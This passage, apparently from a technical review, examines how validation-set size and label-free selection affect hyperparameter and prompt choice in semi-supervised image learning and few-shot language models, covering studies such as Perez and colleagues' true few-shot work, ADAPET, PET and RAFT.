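Other teams kept tuning but used fewer labels for it. *DMT* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) cut the usual CIFAR-10 validation set from 5,000 images to 200, so each image counted for half a point of accuracy. The method reached roughly 94% accuracy with 4,000 training labels, and at that accuracy the standard deviation of a score on 200 images is about 1.7 points. It beat its closest competitor by 0.19 points on the test set, a difference too small for such a validation set to detect.

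Feng and colleagues changed the score to get more information out of each image. A correct prediction earned the probability the network gave the correct class, instead of 1. Two networks that both classify 188 of the 200 images correctly can then receive different scores. Feng and colleagues found this useful for choosing among a few values of one hyperparameter.

The finer score failed in comparisons between networks trained with and without mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images. Mixup changes how confident a network is, so the score no longer reflected accuracy alone. A finer score therefore helps only when choosing between candidates whose probabilities are comparable.

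Goschenhofer, Hvingelby and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Semi-supervised Learning for Time Series Classification*, used 1,000 validation labels, which they described as rather small compared with the 4,000 or more in recent work. They tuned each method with 500 training labels, reused those settings in experiments with 50 to 1,000, and also used the validation set to choose the final checkpoint. The semi-supervised methods gained most over the baselines with 50 and 100 training labels, where the hidden validation set was ten to 20 times the size of the training set, although the baselines were tuned too.

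### Tuned and borrowed settings on medical images

Huang and colleagues' 2023 study of medical images compared tuning with few labels to copying settings from another dataset. They used 400 training and 400 validation images of kidney cells, 450 of each for colorectal tissue (PathMNIST), 600 of each for retinas (AIROGS), and 1,660 training and 235 validation images of heart ultrasound (TMED-2). An earlier benchmark used 23,640 validation images for the kidney cells, with only 80 or 400 for training.

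The researchers gave each of 16 algorithms the same computing time on one graphics processor, between 25 and 100 hours depending on the dataset. Within that time they drew random settings, trained a network with each and kept the checkpoint with the best validation score so far. They scored networks by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class, because some classes were rare.

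Test accuracy rose almost steadily over time for all 16 algorithms, and Huang and colleagues took this as evidence that small validation sets suffice for tuning. Part of any such rise comes from training rather than tuning, since the first network also improves as it trains.

A second, more informative comparison gave tuning and copied settings the same label budget. For 13 semi-supervised and self-supervised algorithms, the team either tuned the settings on the validation images or copied the best settings from CIFAR-10 or the kidney images and trained on the training and validation images together. (Self-supervised methods first train on unlabeled images alone and fit a classifier afterwards.) Tuning therefore left fewer labeled images for training. The team ran all 13 algorithms on two datasets and seven on the retinas, which makes 33 cases. Tuning beat the CIFAR-10 settings in 24 cases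 and the kidney settings in 24, so copying from a medical dataset worked no better than copying from CIFAR-10's images of animals and vehicles.

The semi-supervised methods differed greatly in how well their CIFAR-10 settings worked on other datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, first with tuning and then with the CIFAR-10 settings.

| Method | Colorectal tissue | Heart ultrasound | Retinas |
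|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 79.11 / 79.73 | 95.06 / 95.73 | 66.92 / 65.50 |
| FlexMatch | 80.91 / 80.23 | 93.77 / 93.70 | 67.23 / 74.52 |
| MixMatch | 82.24 / 73.51 | 94.71 / 74.73 | 77.14 / training failed |
| Mean Teacher | 68.21 / 56.13 | 93.70 / 58.26 | not run |

Copying settings from a benchmark made FixMatch at most 1.4 points worse and sometimes improved it, which supports its designers' decision to fix the settings. Copying made MixMatch and Mean Teacher between 9 and 35 points worse when training succeeded. Benchmark settings are therefore a reasonable substitute for tuning with some methods but not others, and a user cannot tell which without labels from the new task. Although FixMatch is easy to set, even the tuned version was 4.5 points worse on the retinal images than the best network trained on labeled images alone.

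These results also count against the suggestion that standard practice might be adequate for comparing methods, because the ranking can change with how the settings are chosen. With tuning, MixMatch came first of the seven algorithms on the retinal images and FlexMatch came sixth. With the settings from CIFAR-10, FlexMatch came first and MixMatch failed to train.

Small validation sets worked here because the settings differed so much in accuracy. The retina validation set contains only 60 images with glaucoma, and those count for half of the score. If both classes have 70% accuracy, the standard deviation of the balanced accuracy is about 3 points, much less than the 15 points MixMatch lost there with the settings from the kidney images.

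The team also used the validation images to choose which checkpoint of each tuned network to keep, which gave these networks another advantage. Huang and colleagues found that neighboring epochs with similarly low training losses could differ by more than 5 points in test accuracy. This fits the German normalization result of 2019 and means that some of the benefit credited to tuning comes from early stopping.

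### Choosing settings without any labels

The remaining option is to select settings using only unlabeled data, which is abundant in semi-supervised learning. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, did this for networks that start from CLIP or DINOv2, two large vision models trained on millions of images. They chose six datasets on which these models do poorly without further training, and used two label counts for each. The total number of labels ranges from 20 to 2,382.

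Zhang and colleagues scored each candidate setting on a held-out set of unlabeled images, using seven criteria from earlier work that need no true labels. Four are standard measures of how well two groupings of the same items agree. Others measure properties such as how varied the network's outputs are. Earlier research on a related problem had found that no single criterion was reliable, so they ranked all candidates by each criterion and chose the setting with the best average rank.

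To check the procedure, they compared the test accuracy of the setting it chose with the highest test accuracy of any setting in the search (oracle selection). The table shows the average shortfall over all combinations of dataset, label count, method, pretrained model and fine-tuning technique.

| Way of choosing the setting | Average shortfall from the oracle (points) |
|---|---|
| Average rank over seven criteria | 2.6 |
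| Best single criteria (three tied) | 2.8 |
| Worst single criterion | 12.0 |
| Random choice | 8.9 |

Label-free selection recovers most of the performance lost by choosing at random. Averaging ranks across criteria improved on the best single criteria by only 0.2 points, and its main value is that users don't need to know in advance which criteria to trust. The shortfall from the oracle had a standard deviation of 4.3 points, so a user with one dataset could do much worse than the average. The oracle's score is slightly inflated because it is the highest of many test scores.

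Zhang and colleagues used this procedure to compare FixMatch and three later semi-supervised methods with training on the labeled images alone. In the main comparison, they adjusted only a small part of each pretrained model or a small module added to it. This usually works better than retraining the whole model when labels are few. When results were averaged over the 12 settings, the semi-supervised methods beat labeled-only training in only three of 16 comparisons.

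With DINOv2, the semi-supervised methods trailed by 3.1 to 8.4 points, more than the average loss from imperfect tuning. With CLIP, most differences were under 2.6 points in either direction, and better-chosen settings could have changed the order. These methods may also lose more from imperfect tuning, as MixMatch and Mean Teacher did on medical images, but Zhang and colleagues report only the average loss across methods.

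They then proposed a method with fewer settings to choose. Several fine-tuned models each label all the unlabeled images, and a final model trains on their averaged votes. The method keeps every image, however uncertain its label, so it has no confidence threshold to tune, and it needs only one round of labeling. Its average accuracy was 60.5% to 61.5%, which is 4.8 to 9.9 points above labeled-only training. Part of that lead may come from combining CLIP and DINOv2, since each competing method started from only one of them.

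## 2021: Few-shot prompting without extra labeled examples

The methods so far make up for missing labels with unlabeled data, but large language models offered another way to manage with few labels. A language model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, so a user can get it to do a task by writing a prompt that the answer would naturally continue. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples first. To find out where Marie Curie was born, a user might write "The birthplace of Dante was Florence. The birthplace of Mozart was Salzburg. The birthplace of Marie Curie was" and let the model continue. Nobody retrains the model, so the examples influence the answer only as part of the text it continues.

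*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) made few-shot prompting famous with GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few, so a handful of labeled examples seemed to be enough.

### Wording and order

A language model computes the probability of each possible next word from all the preceding text, so any change to the prompt can change the answer. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) gave a small version of GPT-3 four labeled examples from SST-2, a task of classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They kept the format fixed and tried the examples in every order. With one set of four, accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, in the worst order to 93.4% in the best.

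Newer models are still sensitive to prompt format. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that changing only the separator between examples can shift accuracy by 30 points, although it also cites evidence that the order of examples matters much less when the prompt contains hundreds of them.

Four examples can be ordered in 24 ways. Someone with thousands of labeled sentences can score all 24 orders and keep the best, but someone with only the four labels has to guess. *Order Matters* (2025) lists trying orders on a development set (another name for a validation set) as one of the usual remedies. Choosing a prompt is therefore model selection, and the labels used for it should count toward the label budget.

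In *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020) measured how much labeled validation data helps when a small model is fine-tuned on a few examples written as prompts. The average score on four language tasks was 80.6 with settings copied from earlier work and no validation set, 82.3 with a validation set as large as the training set, and 85.7 with a validation set ten times that size. They used the equal-sized set for their main results because the larger one would have given their method an advantage.

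### Three meanings of "few-shot"

In *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) asked how well few-shot methods perform when the few examples are the only labels available. They first separated three settings that researchers had been calling by the same name.

Let A be a learning algorithm, which here includes the prompt, the hyperparameters and the model's design. Let R stand for the random factors that affect the result, such as the order of the examples. The aim is to find the A with the lowest expected loss on new examples:

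EL(A, R) = E[ L( A(D_train, R); D_val ) ]

where L is the loss, and the expectation is over training sets D_train and validation sets D_val. The three settings differ in the data a researcher may use to estimate this quantity.

In multi-distribution few-shot learning, the researcher has data from many other tasks and picks the algorithm that works best on them. Kann and colleagues' use of stopping points from other languages is an example. In tuned few-shot learning, the algorithm learns from a few examples of the target task, but the researcher chooses the algorithm on a large validation set from that same task. Perez and colleagues put GPT-3 in this group because Brown and colleagues had tried different phrasings and numbers of examples to improve its validation accuracy. In true few-shot learning, the researcher has only the small training set and must use it both for learning and for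 choosing the algorithm.

Perez and colleagues argue that few-shot learning tuned on a validation set is not really few-shot, and should be compared with ordinary supervised learning on all |D_train| + |D_val| labeled examples. They also doubt papers that report using no validation set and choosing hyperparameters by an educated guess, because they think the algorithms in those papers are too elaborate to have been designed without validation scores. They offer no direct evidence for this inference.

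### Choosing a prompt with five examples

Perez and colleagues tested two ways of estimating the expected loss from the training examples alone. Both split the examples into K parts, or folds. The first is cross-validation, as described in the first section:

CV = (1/K) · Σ L( A(all folds except k); fold k )

The second criterion, minimum description length (MDL), scores each fold after training only on the folds before it:

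MDL = (1/K) · Σ L( A(folds 1 to k − 1); fold k )

In both, the sum runs over k from 1 to K. With five examples and one per fold, "training" means putting the other four in the prompt. The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer.

Suppose a user is choosing between two wordings, A and B, for the birthplace question. The probabilities below are invented.

| Wording and criterion | p for example 1 | p for example 2 | p for example 3 | p for example 4 | p for example 5 | Average loss |
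|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, cross-validation | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| B, cross-validation | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| A, MDL | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.52 |
| B, MDL | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.38 |

Under cross-validation, the model sees the other four examples when it predicts each one. Under MDL, it sees none before example 1, one before example 2, and so on up to four before example 5. Example 5 has the same probability under both criteria because the model sees the same text. Cross-validation selects A, while MDL selects B because B does better when the model has seen few examples.

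The name "minimum description length" (MDL) comes from data compression. If a sender and a receiver share the model, the sender can transmit each correct answer in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives that answer. The five answers take about 11 bits with wording A and 10 with B, and a method that compresses the labels well should also predict new ones well. MDL also takes less compute than cross-validation, which needs five passes. A language model computes a probability for every word as it reads, so one pass through the five examples gives all five losses.

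Perez and colleagues used the loss instead of accuracy because accuracy on five examples can take only six values, so some of a dozen candidate prompts would have to tie.

### Nine models and 41 relations

Perez and colleagues ran their main experiment on LAMA, a benchmark that tests whether language models can retrieve facts. They used 41 relations, such as a person's birthplace, and left out questions that give away their own answer, such as who created the Apple Watch. Each relation had up to 16 candidate prompts, 12 on average. One was written by hand for LAMA, and the rest were either mined from Wikipedia or generated by automatic paraphrasing.

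They tested nine models, from one with 82 million parameters to the largest GPT-3. For each prompt, they ran the five examples in all 120 possible orders and added a different test question to each. They used the same 120 runs to compute the cross-validation score, the MDL score and the accuracy on the 120 test questions. They repeated this with five training sets. Then they compared the accuracy of the prompts chosen by the two criteria with that of the best prompt, the worst prompt and the average over all prompts, which is the expected accuracy of a prompt picked at random.

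The chosen prompts were 5 to 7 points less accurate than the best ones and closed 20 to 40% of the gap between the average prompt and the best. These ranges imply that the gap was roughly 6 to 12 points and that selection recovered 1 to 5 of them.

Results varied widely around the small average gain. For most model sizes, cross-validation picked a better-than-average prompt only about 56% of the time, and MDL about 55%. In about 27% of cases, the chosen prompt was about 13 points worse than average. Results varied most for the largest GPT-3, where the chosen prompt was 40 points worse than average in 5% of cases. Cross-validation found the best prompt for that model in 21% of cases, compared with 9% by chance.

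Perez and colleagues tried to avoid bad choices by preferring prompts whose scores were stable across orders. They added a multiple α of the standard deviation to the cross-validation loss:

CV_α = E[CV] + α · √Var[CV]

For the largest GPT-3, cross-validation beat the average prompt 50% of the time, and only 51% of the time with α = 2.

They concluded that choosing prompts gets less reliable as models grow, perhaps because larger models draw more complicated boundaries between answers, so checking a prompt takes more examples. The evidence for this trend comes from one family of models. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) cites a later finding that larger models are comparatively robust to changes in the prompt. But even if the prompt matters less in larger models, five examples could still be a poor guide to which prompt is best.

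The choice of prompt can also reverse comparisons between models. A smaller model often beat a larger one when its prompt was chosen on held-out labels and the larger model's prompt was chosen on five examples. A researcher who tunes the prompt for only one model could mistake the benefit of extra labels for an advantage of the model.

### Was the best prompt really that good?

The 5-to-7-point shortfall is probably overstated. Perez and colleagues identified the best prompt by its accuracy on the 120 test questions and reported its accuracy on the same questions, which introduces the best-of-k bias described in the first section. Averaging over 41 relations and five training sets doesn't remove this bias, because the maximum is biased upward every time.

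At 40% accuracy, a score on 120 questions has a standard deviation of 4.5 points. If 12 prompts were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would appear 7.3 points better than the average through luck alone. Real prompts differ in quality and tend to fail on the same questions. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5 and the measured gap between average and best is 9 points, the middle of the range above, then about 3 of the 9 points come from luck, according to the first section's formula for splitting a winner's lead. Removing those 3 points would cut a shortfall of 6 points in half. This estimate is rough because the correlation is a guess.

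Comparisons with the average prompt avoid this problem because they use no test labels to choose either side, so they are the stronger evidence. Noise on 120 questions pulls the success rate toward 50%, so the true rate is probably somewhat above 55%, but noise of a few points cannot produce frequent 13-point drops.

The average prompt may not represent what a user without labels would choose. Many of the candidates are machine-generated, and a person would probably reject some of them on sight. Perez and colleagues acknowledge that heuristics they did not explore might work.

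They found a similar pattern on three classification tasks with only three or four handwritten prompts each. Two of these, RTE and CommitmentBank (CB), ask whether one sentence entails another, and Word-in-Context (WiC) asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The chosen prompt was almost always less accurate than the best one. Depending on the model, cross-validation beat the average prompt 38 to 82% of the time on WiC and 1 to 83% of the time on CB. These extremes are weak evidence about any particular model, because each task had only five training sets and CB has a very small validation set.

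### More examples and more computation

Five examples are very few, so Perez and colleagues repeated the LAMA experiment with 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40. They used only the seven smaller models, since the larger ones would have cost too much. Neither criterion chose consistently better prompts than it had with five examples, even when given 40.

A rough calculation suggests that 40 examples are far too few. If two prompts differ by 5 points in accuracy, and on 20% of questions exactly one of them is wrong, the formula for paired comparisons in the 2018 section shows that about 300 examples are needed to tell them apart. The loss provides more information per example than accuracy does, so the true requirement may be lower. Still, the calculation helps explain why no trend appeared between 5 and 40 examples. The GPT models of the time could read only about 1,500 words at once, which left little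 room for more examples.

More computation did not help either. Scoring the same examples in more orders stopped improving the choice after one pass for MDL and after one pass per example for cross-validation. Three other criteria did no better: a Bayesian form of cross-validation, a blend of cross-validation and MDL, and a criterion that scored the probability of the questions as well as the answers.

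All these figures are averages over different orders of the examples. A user has to choose one order, which adds variation that the experiment leaves out.

### ADAPET and its validation labels

The second experiment tested hyperparameters instead of prompts. It used ADAPET, which Tam, Menon and colleagues (2021) developed from an earlier method, PET, in *Improving and Simplifying Pattern Exploiting Training*. Both methods fine-tune a model far smaller than GPT-3 on 32 labeled examples per task, and both turn each task into filling in a blank. For example, to decide whether "Oil prices fall back" entails "Oil prices rise", the model reads "Oil prices fall back? ___, Oil prices rise" and fills the blank with "Yes" or "No".

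PET trains models on several such patterns and combines them by having them label unlabeled examples, about 9,000 per task on average. A variant, iPET, repeats the process with a growing training set. ADAPET uses no unlabeled data. To get more from each labeled example, it also hides some of the input words and trains the model to restore them, given the correct label. The share of hidden words, called the masking rate, is a hyperparameter.

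Tam and colleagues evaluated ADAPET on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks. They disclosed using the full validation set to choose the masking rate and the stopping point, reasoning that PET's developers had presumably done the same when choosing the hyperparameters that ADAPET copied. The validation sets, whose sizes Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) list in *SuperGLUE*, contain about 15,400 examples in total, compared with 256 in the eight training sets.

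Tam and colleagues also tried up to six patterns per task and reported the validation score of the best. The best pattern can change with the length of training. On COPA, a task about causes and effects, the two patterns differ only in whether quotation marks surround the two possible answers. ADAPET scored 89% with quotation marks and 77% without them after 1,000 training steps, but 73% with them and 89% without in a run of 250 steps. They chose the best pattern using COPA's 100 validation examples.

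### Sixteen settings and 32 labels

Perez and colleagues considered 16 combinations of four stopping points (250, 500, 750 and 1,000 steps) and four masking rates (7.5, 10, 10.5 and 15%). They used the first pattern for every task to avoid patterns chosen on validation data, then chose among the combinations using only the 32 training examples.

For cross-validation, Perez and colleagues used eight folds of four examples. For MDL, they trained on the first 16 examples, scored the next two, added those to the training data and continued until they had used all 32. With both methods, they then retrained on all 32 examples using the chosen combination. They repeated everything with four different training sets. The scores below are averages over the eight tasks, measured on SuperGLUE's validation data.

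| How the setting was chosen | Average score | Standard deviation over training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 on validation data (oracle selection) | 77.2 | 0.9 |
| Average over all 16 | 73.9 | 1.2 |
| MDL | 73.4 | 2.8 |
| Cross-validation | 73.0 | 2.1 |
| Worst of 16 | 69.4 | 1.5 |

With 32 labels, neither criterion did better than picking a combination at random. The differences among the three middle rows are well within the variation between training sets. Oracle selection scored 3.3 points above the average combination and almost exactly matched the 77.3 that Tam and colleagues published.

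ADAPET had looked like the best few-shot method, ahead of the older methods' published scores of 76.8 for iPET and 74.1 for PET. With settings chosen from 32 labels, it fell below both. Perez and colleagues took this as an example of how validation labels can create a false appearance of progress.

The methods were not compared under equal conditions. PET and iPET kept their published scores, which used hyperparameters that Perez and colleagues themselves suspect depend on validation data. Both also use several patterns and thousands of unlabeled examples, while ADAPET was limited to one pattern per task. ADAPET trails PET by about one point, which is less than its own score varies across training sets. The experiment shows that ADAPET's lead depended on how its settings were chosen, but not that PET would still be ahead if its settings had also been chosen with only 32 labels.

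The true few-shot scores may also be too high, because the 16 candidates came from earlier tuning. Tam and colleagues had compared masking rates from 7.5% to 15% on validation data before settling on 10.5%. Someone without that tuning would have had to search a wider range, including worse settings. The learning rate and other inherited values were never chosen under true few-shot conditions.

### Luck in the ADAPET gap

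Perez and colleagues chose the best ADAPET combination and scored it on the same validation data, so part of its lead is due to luck, as with the best LAMA prompt. Some of SuperGLUE's validation sets are tiny. The table gives accuracy or exact-match scores for seven of the eight tasks. It leaves out MultiRC, a reading task whose listed validation size counts single answers, while exact match is scored on whole questions. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the lead that the best of 16 equally good combinations would have over the average if their errors were independent.

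| Task | Validation examples | Average of 16 | Best of 16 | Gap (points) | Gap from luck alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB | 57 | 85.9% | 89.8% | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| COPA | 100 | 81.1% | 84.8% | 3.7 | 6.9 |
| WSC | 104 | 82.5% | 86.6% | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| RTE | 278 | 70.8% | 76.7% | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| WiC | 638 | 51.5% | 54.1% | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 79.0% | 80.9% | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| ReCoRD | about 10,000 | 78.3% | 80.4% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

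Errors are not independent here, because all 16 combinations are evaluated on the same examples and four of them can be checkpoints of a single run. Luck therefore contributes less than the last column suggests. Still, the gap averages 4.4 points on the four tasks with fewer than 300 validation examples and 2.2 on the other three, which is the pattern luck would produce. Luck could account for the entire gap on CB, COPA and WSC, but it can account for very little on ReCoRD, so the best combination there really was better by nearly 2 points.

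SuperGLUE also has test sets with hidden labels, which give a check on the published scores. ADAPET's average fell from 77.3 on validation data to 76.0 on test data, GPT-3's from 73.2 to 71.8, iPET's from 76.8 to 75.4, and PET's from 74.1 to 74.0. Some of these drops may mean only that the test questions are harder. If ADAPET's validation score were too high by the full 1.3 points, and the score of the best of the 16 combinations were too high by the same amount, that combination's lead over the average one would shrink from 3.3 points to 2.0.

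ADAPET also stayed ahead of iPET and PET on the hidden test set, so its published lead was not just luck on the validation examples. Much of the gain from the hidden validation labels was a real improvement in accuracy, but a user with 32 labels could not have obtained it in the same way.

Variation between training runs explains another part of the gap. Fine-tuning a language model on a few examples can give quite different results from one run to the next, even with identical settings. Oracle selection keeps the trained model that scored best, including any real accuracy gained from a good run. Cross-validation loses that gain because it picks a combination of settings and then trains a new model with it. Even a perfect method for choosing settings would therefore have trailed the oracle somewhat.

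Perez and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for their most pessimistic result. In a preliminary analysis, they increased the number of training examples to see when cross-validation would start to pick better-than-average combinations. It took more than 2,000 to 3,000 examples on two tasks, and 9,000 were not enough on BoolQ.

Huang and colleagues did tune successfully on a few hundred medical images, but their candidate settings differed far more in accuracy than the 16 ADAPET combinations, which are close together in a range that Tam and colleagues had already narrowed. On BoolQ, the best and worst of the 16 differ by only 6 points.

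### Reporting rules and the CLIP prompts

Perez and colleagues proposed rules for future work, partly inspired by Oliver and colleagues' 2018 retest. Researchers should report every prompt and hyperparameter they considered and how they chose among them. They should count as training data any example that influenced a decision, including decisions about the model's design or the training objective. After choosing an algorithm, they should evaluate it directly on the test set, ideally once, and use the validation set only afterwards, for additional analyses. They should not reuse hyperparameters that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark.

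The last rule is the hardest to follow because much of what researchers knew by 2021 about fine-tuning on few examples came from SuperGLUE and similar benchmarks, and nobody can retune every choice inherited from that work using only 32 examples. Perez and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks may have to keep large test sets private and release only a few labeled examples. They also think assuming some additional data, such as related tasks or unlabeled examples, is more promising than pursuing true few-shot learning, provided researchers state the assumption.

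Their rules also apply to zero-shot methods, which use no labeled examples. OpenAI's CLIP learned from images paired with text. It classifies a photograph by comparing it with a prompt for each possible class, which is a short description of that class. OpenAI reported that CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet without using any of the 1.28 million labeled images that ResNet-50 had trained on.

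Perez and colleagues found in CLIP's published code that its developers had tuned the prompts and class names extensively on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images. The developers had credited the prompts alone with a gain of 5 points. With so many images, luck in picking the best of several prompts adds a negligible amount to the measured accuracy, so the gain is real, but it came from labels that a zero-shot user would not have. As with FixMatch's borrowed settings, this objection does not apply to someone who uses the same prompts on a new collection of photographs.

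## 2021 to 2026: How few-shot research responded

Perez and colleagues found that a handful of labels is too few to choose a good prompt or hyperparameter. Some researchers responded by combining all the candidates instead of choosing one. Others still chose one, but either counted the validation labels as part of the few-shot data or chose prompts using only unlabeled text.

### Combining prompts instead of choosing one

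Schick and Schütze (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Prompts*, argued that prompt-based training can work without a validation set. They had developed PET, which trains its final classifier on the combined labels of several models, each trained with one prompt pattern. They accepted that nobody can reliably pick the best pattern from a few examples, and tested whether PET makes that choice unnecessary.

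They used three tasks: sorting news by topic, predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews and sorting Yahoo questions by topic. Each had 10 or 100 labeled training examples and 1,000 unlabeled ones. They wrote 23 patterns per task and trained with all of them. The final classifier was more accurate than the best single-pattern model, which they could identify only from test labels.

Part of this gain comes from the unlabeled text. Even with one pattern, the final classifier did much better than the average single-pattern model. Four patterns were nearly as good as 23, and results barely changed when more than half of the patterns consisted of random words.

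PET still has hyperparameters, which Schick and Schütze left at their defaults. When they varied one hyperparameter at a time, the number of steps and the batch size made little difference. The learning rate mattered most, but 0.00001 and 0.00005, both already common choices, did best on every task. Schick and Schütze also restarted any training run that got fewer than half of its own training examples right or gave every text the same label. Neither check needs extra labels.

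Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2021) found in *FewNLU* that PET's fixed settings were not good enough on a few-shot version of SuperGLUE. Schick and Schütze had avoided SuperGLUE because they thought its tasks were unlike real applications. Whether the fixed settings are good enough may therefore depend on the task, and a user with few labels cannot check this for their own task.

### RAFT and its private test labels

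Schick and Schütze then tested PET on RAFT, a 2021 benchmark by Alex and colleagues with 11 tasks from real applications, such as spotting reports of drug side effects. Each task comes with 50 labeled examples, and the organizers keep the test labels private. The scores below are macro F1, which averages the F1 scores of all classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

| Method | Average over 11 tasks | Lowest task score | Highest task score |
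|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 62.7 | 29.9 | 93.7 |
| PET | 69.6 | 48.3 | 90.8 |
| Non-expert humans | 73.5 | 46.8 | 91.7 |

PET came close to the human score on seven tasks. One of these, selecting papers for a systematic review, is weak evidence because 49 of the 50 training examples had the same label and the humans did worse than they would have by always giving the most common answer. More than half of PET's total shortfall against the humans comes from detecting hate speech in tweets, where PET scored 48.3 and the humans scored 72.2.

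Like FixMatch on images, PET borrowed its settings for RAFT, mostly from the three earlier tasks, where Schick and Schütze had plenty of test labels. The 50-label budget is accurate because RAFT's own test labels were not used to choose the settings. PET did train its final classifier on the unlabeled test texts it was scored on, as the rules allow. That suits a user with a fixed set of documents to sort, but a user who has to classify new documents later might get a lower score.

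Private labels have drawbacks too. Schick and Schütze could not tell which of their adjustments, including a special procedure for a banking task with 77 possible labels, had helped. They also pointed out that a user cannot know in advance how well PET will do on a new task. Its scores on RAFT ranged from 48 to 91. A leaderboard also returns a score for each submission, so a team that submitted ten versions and kept the best would be using the private labels to choose a version.

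### Settings inherited from earlier papers

*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Min, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) avoided a validation set by copying its settings from earlier work. Its channel method reverses the usual prediction. To classify the film review "A three-hour cinema master class", it compares how probable the review is after "It was great" and after "It was terrible". The usual direct method compares how probable each phrase is after the review.

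"Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification" (2021) compared direct models, which predict the label from the input, with channel models, which score the input given each label. It tested both on 11 datasets with GPT-2 and 16 labeled examples. When the examples were in the prompt, the best channel version had an average accuracy of 58.9%, compared with 55.8% for the best direct version. The gap was larger for worst-case accuracy across different wordings and training examples, at 50.8% against 43.6%. In experiments that trained a small part of the model, the paper chose among three learning rates by the lowest training loss, which requires no extra labels.

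The copied wordings break Perez and colleagues' rule against reusing settings that earlier researchers tuned on the same benchmark. For film reviews, Min and colleagues used four wordings from Gao and colleagues' *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*. Gao and colleagues wrote one by hand. A language model generated the other three, which Gao and colleagues ranked highest using validation labels from SST-2, a film-review dataset that Min and colleagues also used.

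The leak is small because that validation set had only 32 examples. Min and colleagues also tested both methods with the same four wordings and reported the average and worst results instead of selecting one wording. Inherited labels may therefore have raised the accuracy of both methods, but they probably don't explain the channel method's lead. Three datasets used wordings that did not come from Gao and colleagues. The best channel version beat the best direct version on two of them and lost on the third, which is too little evidence to settle the matter.

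Inherited settings can reflect earlier experiments even when they put a new method at a real disadvantage. *Contrastive Learning for Prompt-Based Few-Shot Language Learners* (2022) reuses Gao and colleagues' handwritten prompts with one batch size and a learning rate of 0.00001. It describes the comparison with their published scores as possibly unfair to the new method, partly because Gao and colleagues had tuned batch size and learning rate on validation data. But its learning rate is one of the three values they had searched, and they had chosen those values through pilot experiments on SST-2 and another of the benchmark's datasets. Zheng and colleagues make the general point that researchers choose "fixed" settings with knowledge of earlier test results.

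### Counting the validation labels

Gao and colleagues used 16 training and 16 validation examples per class. Their paper reports about 90% accuracy on most two-class tasks from "only" 32 training examples, but the validation examples bring the total to 64. The table compares their scores with those of standard fine-tuning, which uses no prompt, at three validation set sizes, averaged over four tasks.

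| Validation set | Standard fine-tuning | Prompt-based fine-tuning | Lead of prompt-based (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, settings copied | 72.6 | 80.6 | 8.0 |
| Same size as training set | 73.8 | 82.3 | 8.5 |
| Ten times the training set | 76.1 | 85.7 | 9.6 |

Compared with no validation set, a large one raised both methods' scores and widened the newer method's lead by 1.6 points, so most of the 8-point lead did not depend on validation labels. A hidden validation set would have overstated the newer method's accuracy for a user with few labels, but it would not have created the method's advantage.

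Zheng and colleagues fixed the total at 64 labels and looked for the best way to split them between training and validation. Four-fold cross-validation trains on 48 labels and scores on the other 16, four times. Multi-Splits, which they proposed, makes several random splits. They used four, each with 32 labels for training and 32 for validation. For each strategy, they searched over learning rates, prompts, numbers of steps and another setting, then evaluated the best combination on the test set.

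The settings that Multi-Splits chose had an average test score of 79.0, against 78.7 for cross-validation and 77.0 for minimum description length, the other criterion that Perez and colleagues had tried. The 0.3-point difference between Multi-Splits and cross-validation is smaller than the variation between runs on any single task. The two methods differed more clearly in how well their validation scores ranked the settings. The rank correlation between validation and test scores averaged 0.72 for Multi-Splits and 0.44 for cross-validation. On the yes/no questions of BoolQ, it was 0.71 for Multi-Splits and slightly negative for cross-validation.

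Zheng and colleagues concluded that model selection limits few-shot performance more than a lack of training data does. But they compared only ways of splitting the labels and did not include a randomly chosen setting, so their results don't contradict Perez and colleagues' finding that selection with 32 labels did no better than chance.

*FLEX* (Bragg, Cohan and colleagues, 2021) proposed a stricter benchmark, which provides no validation examples or unlabeled data for its test tasks. Researchers may tune one set of hyperparameters on separate tasks, but must then use it for every test task. Each test gives the model one to five examples per class, and the number can differ from class to class. The paper's simulations indicated that a benchmark needs more than 60 such tests per dataset for trustworthy confidence intervals. Earlier benchmarks had often used 1, 5 or 10, and FLEX uses 90.

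Their own baseline, UniFew, rewrites every task as a multiple-choice question and always trains with the same learning rate. On five tasks from Gao and colleagues' paper, it averaged 85.3%, compared with 87.4% for Gao and colleagues' method, which was tuned separately for each task. Most of the 2.1-point gap came from one task, judging whether a sentence is subjective. UniFew used the same small validation set in this comparison, but only for early stopping. Skipping task-by-task tuning lowered the average only slightly here, although the two methods also differ in other ways.

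### Choosing a prompt without labels

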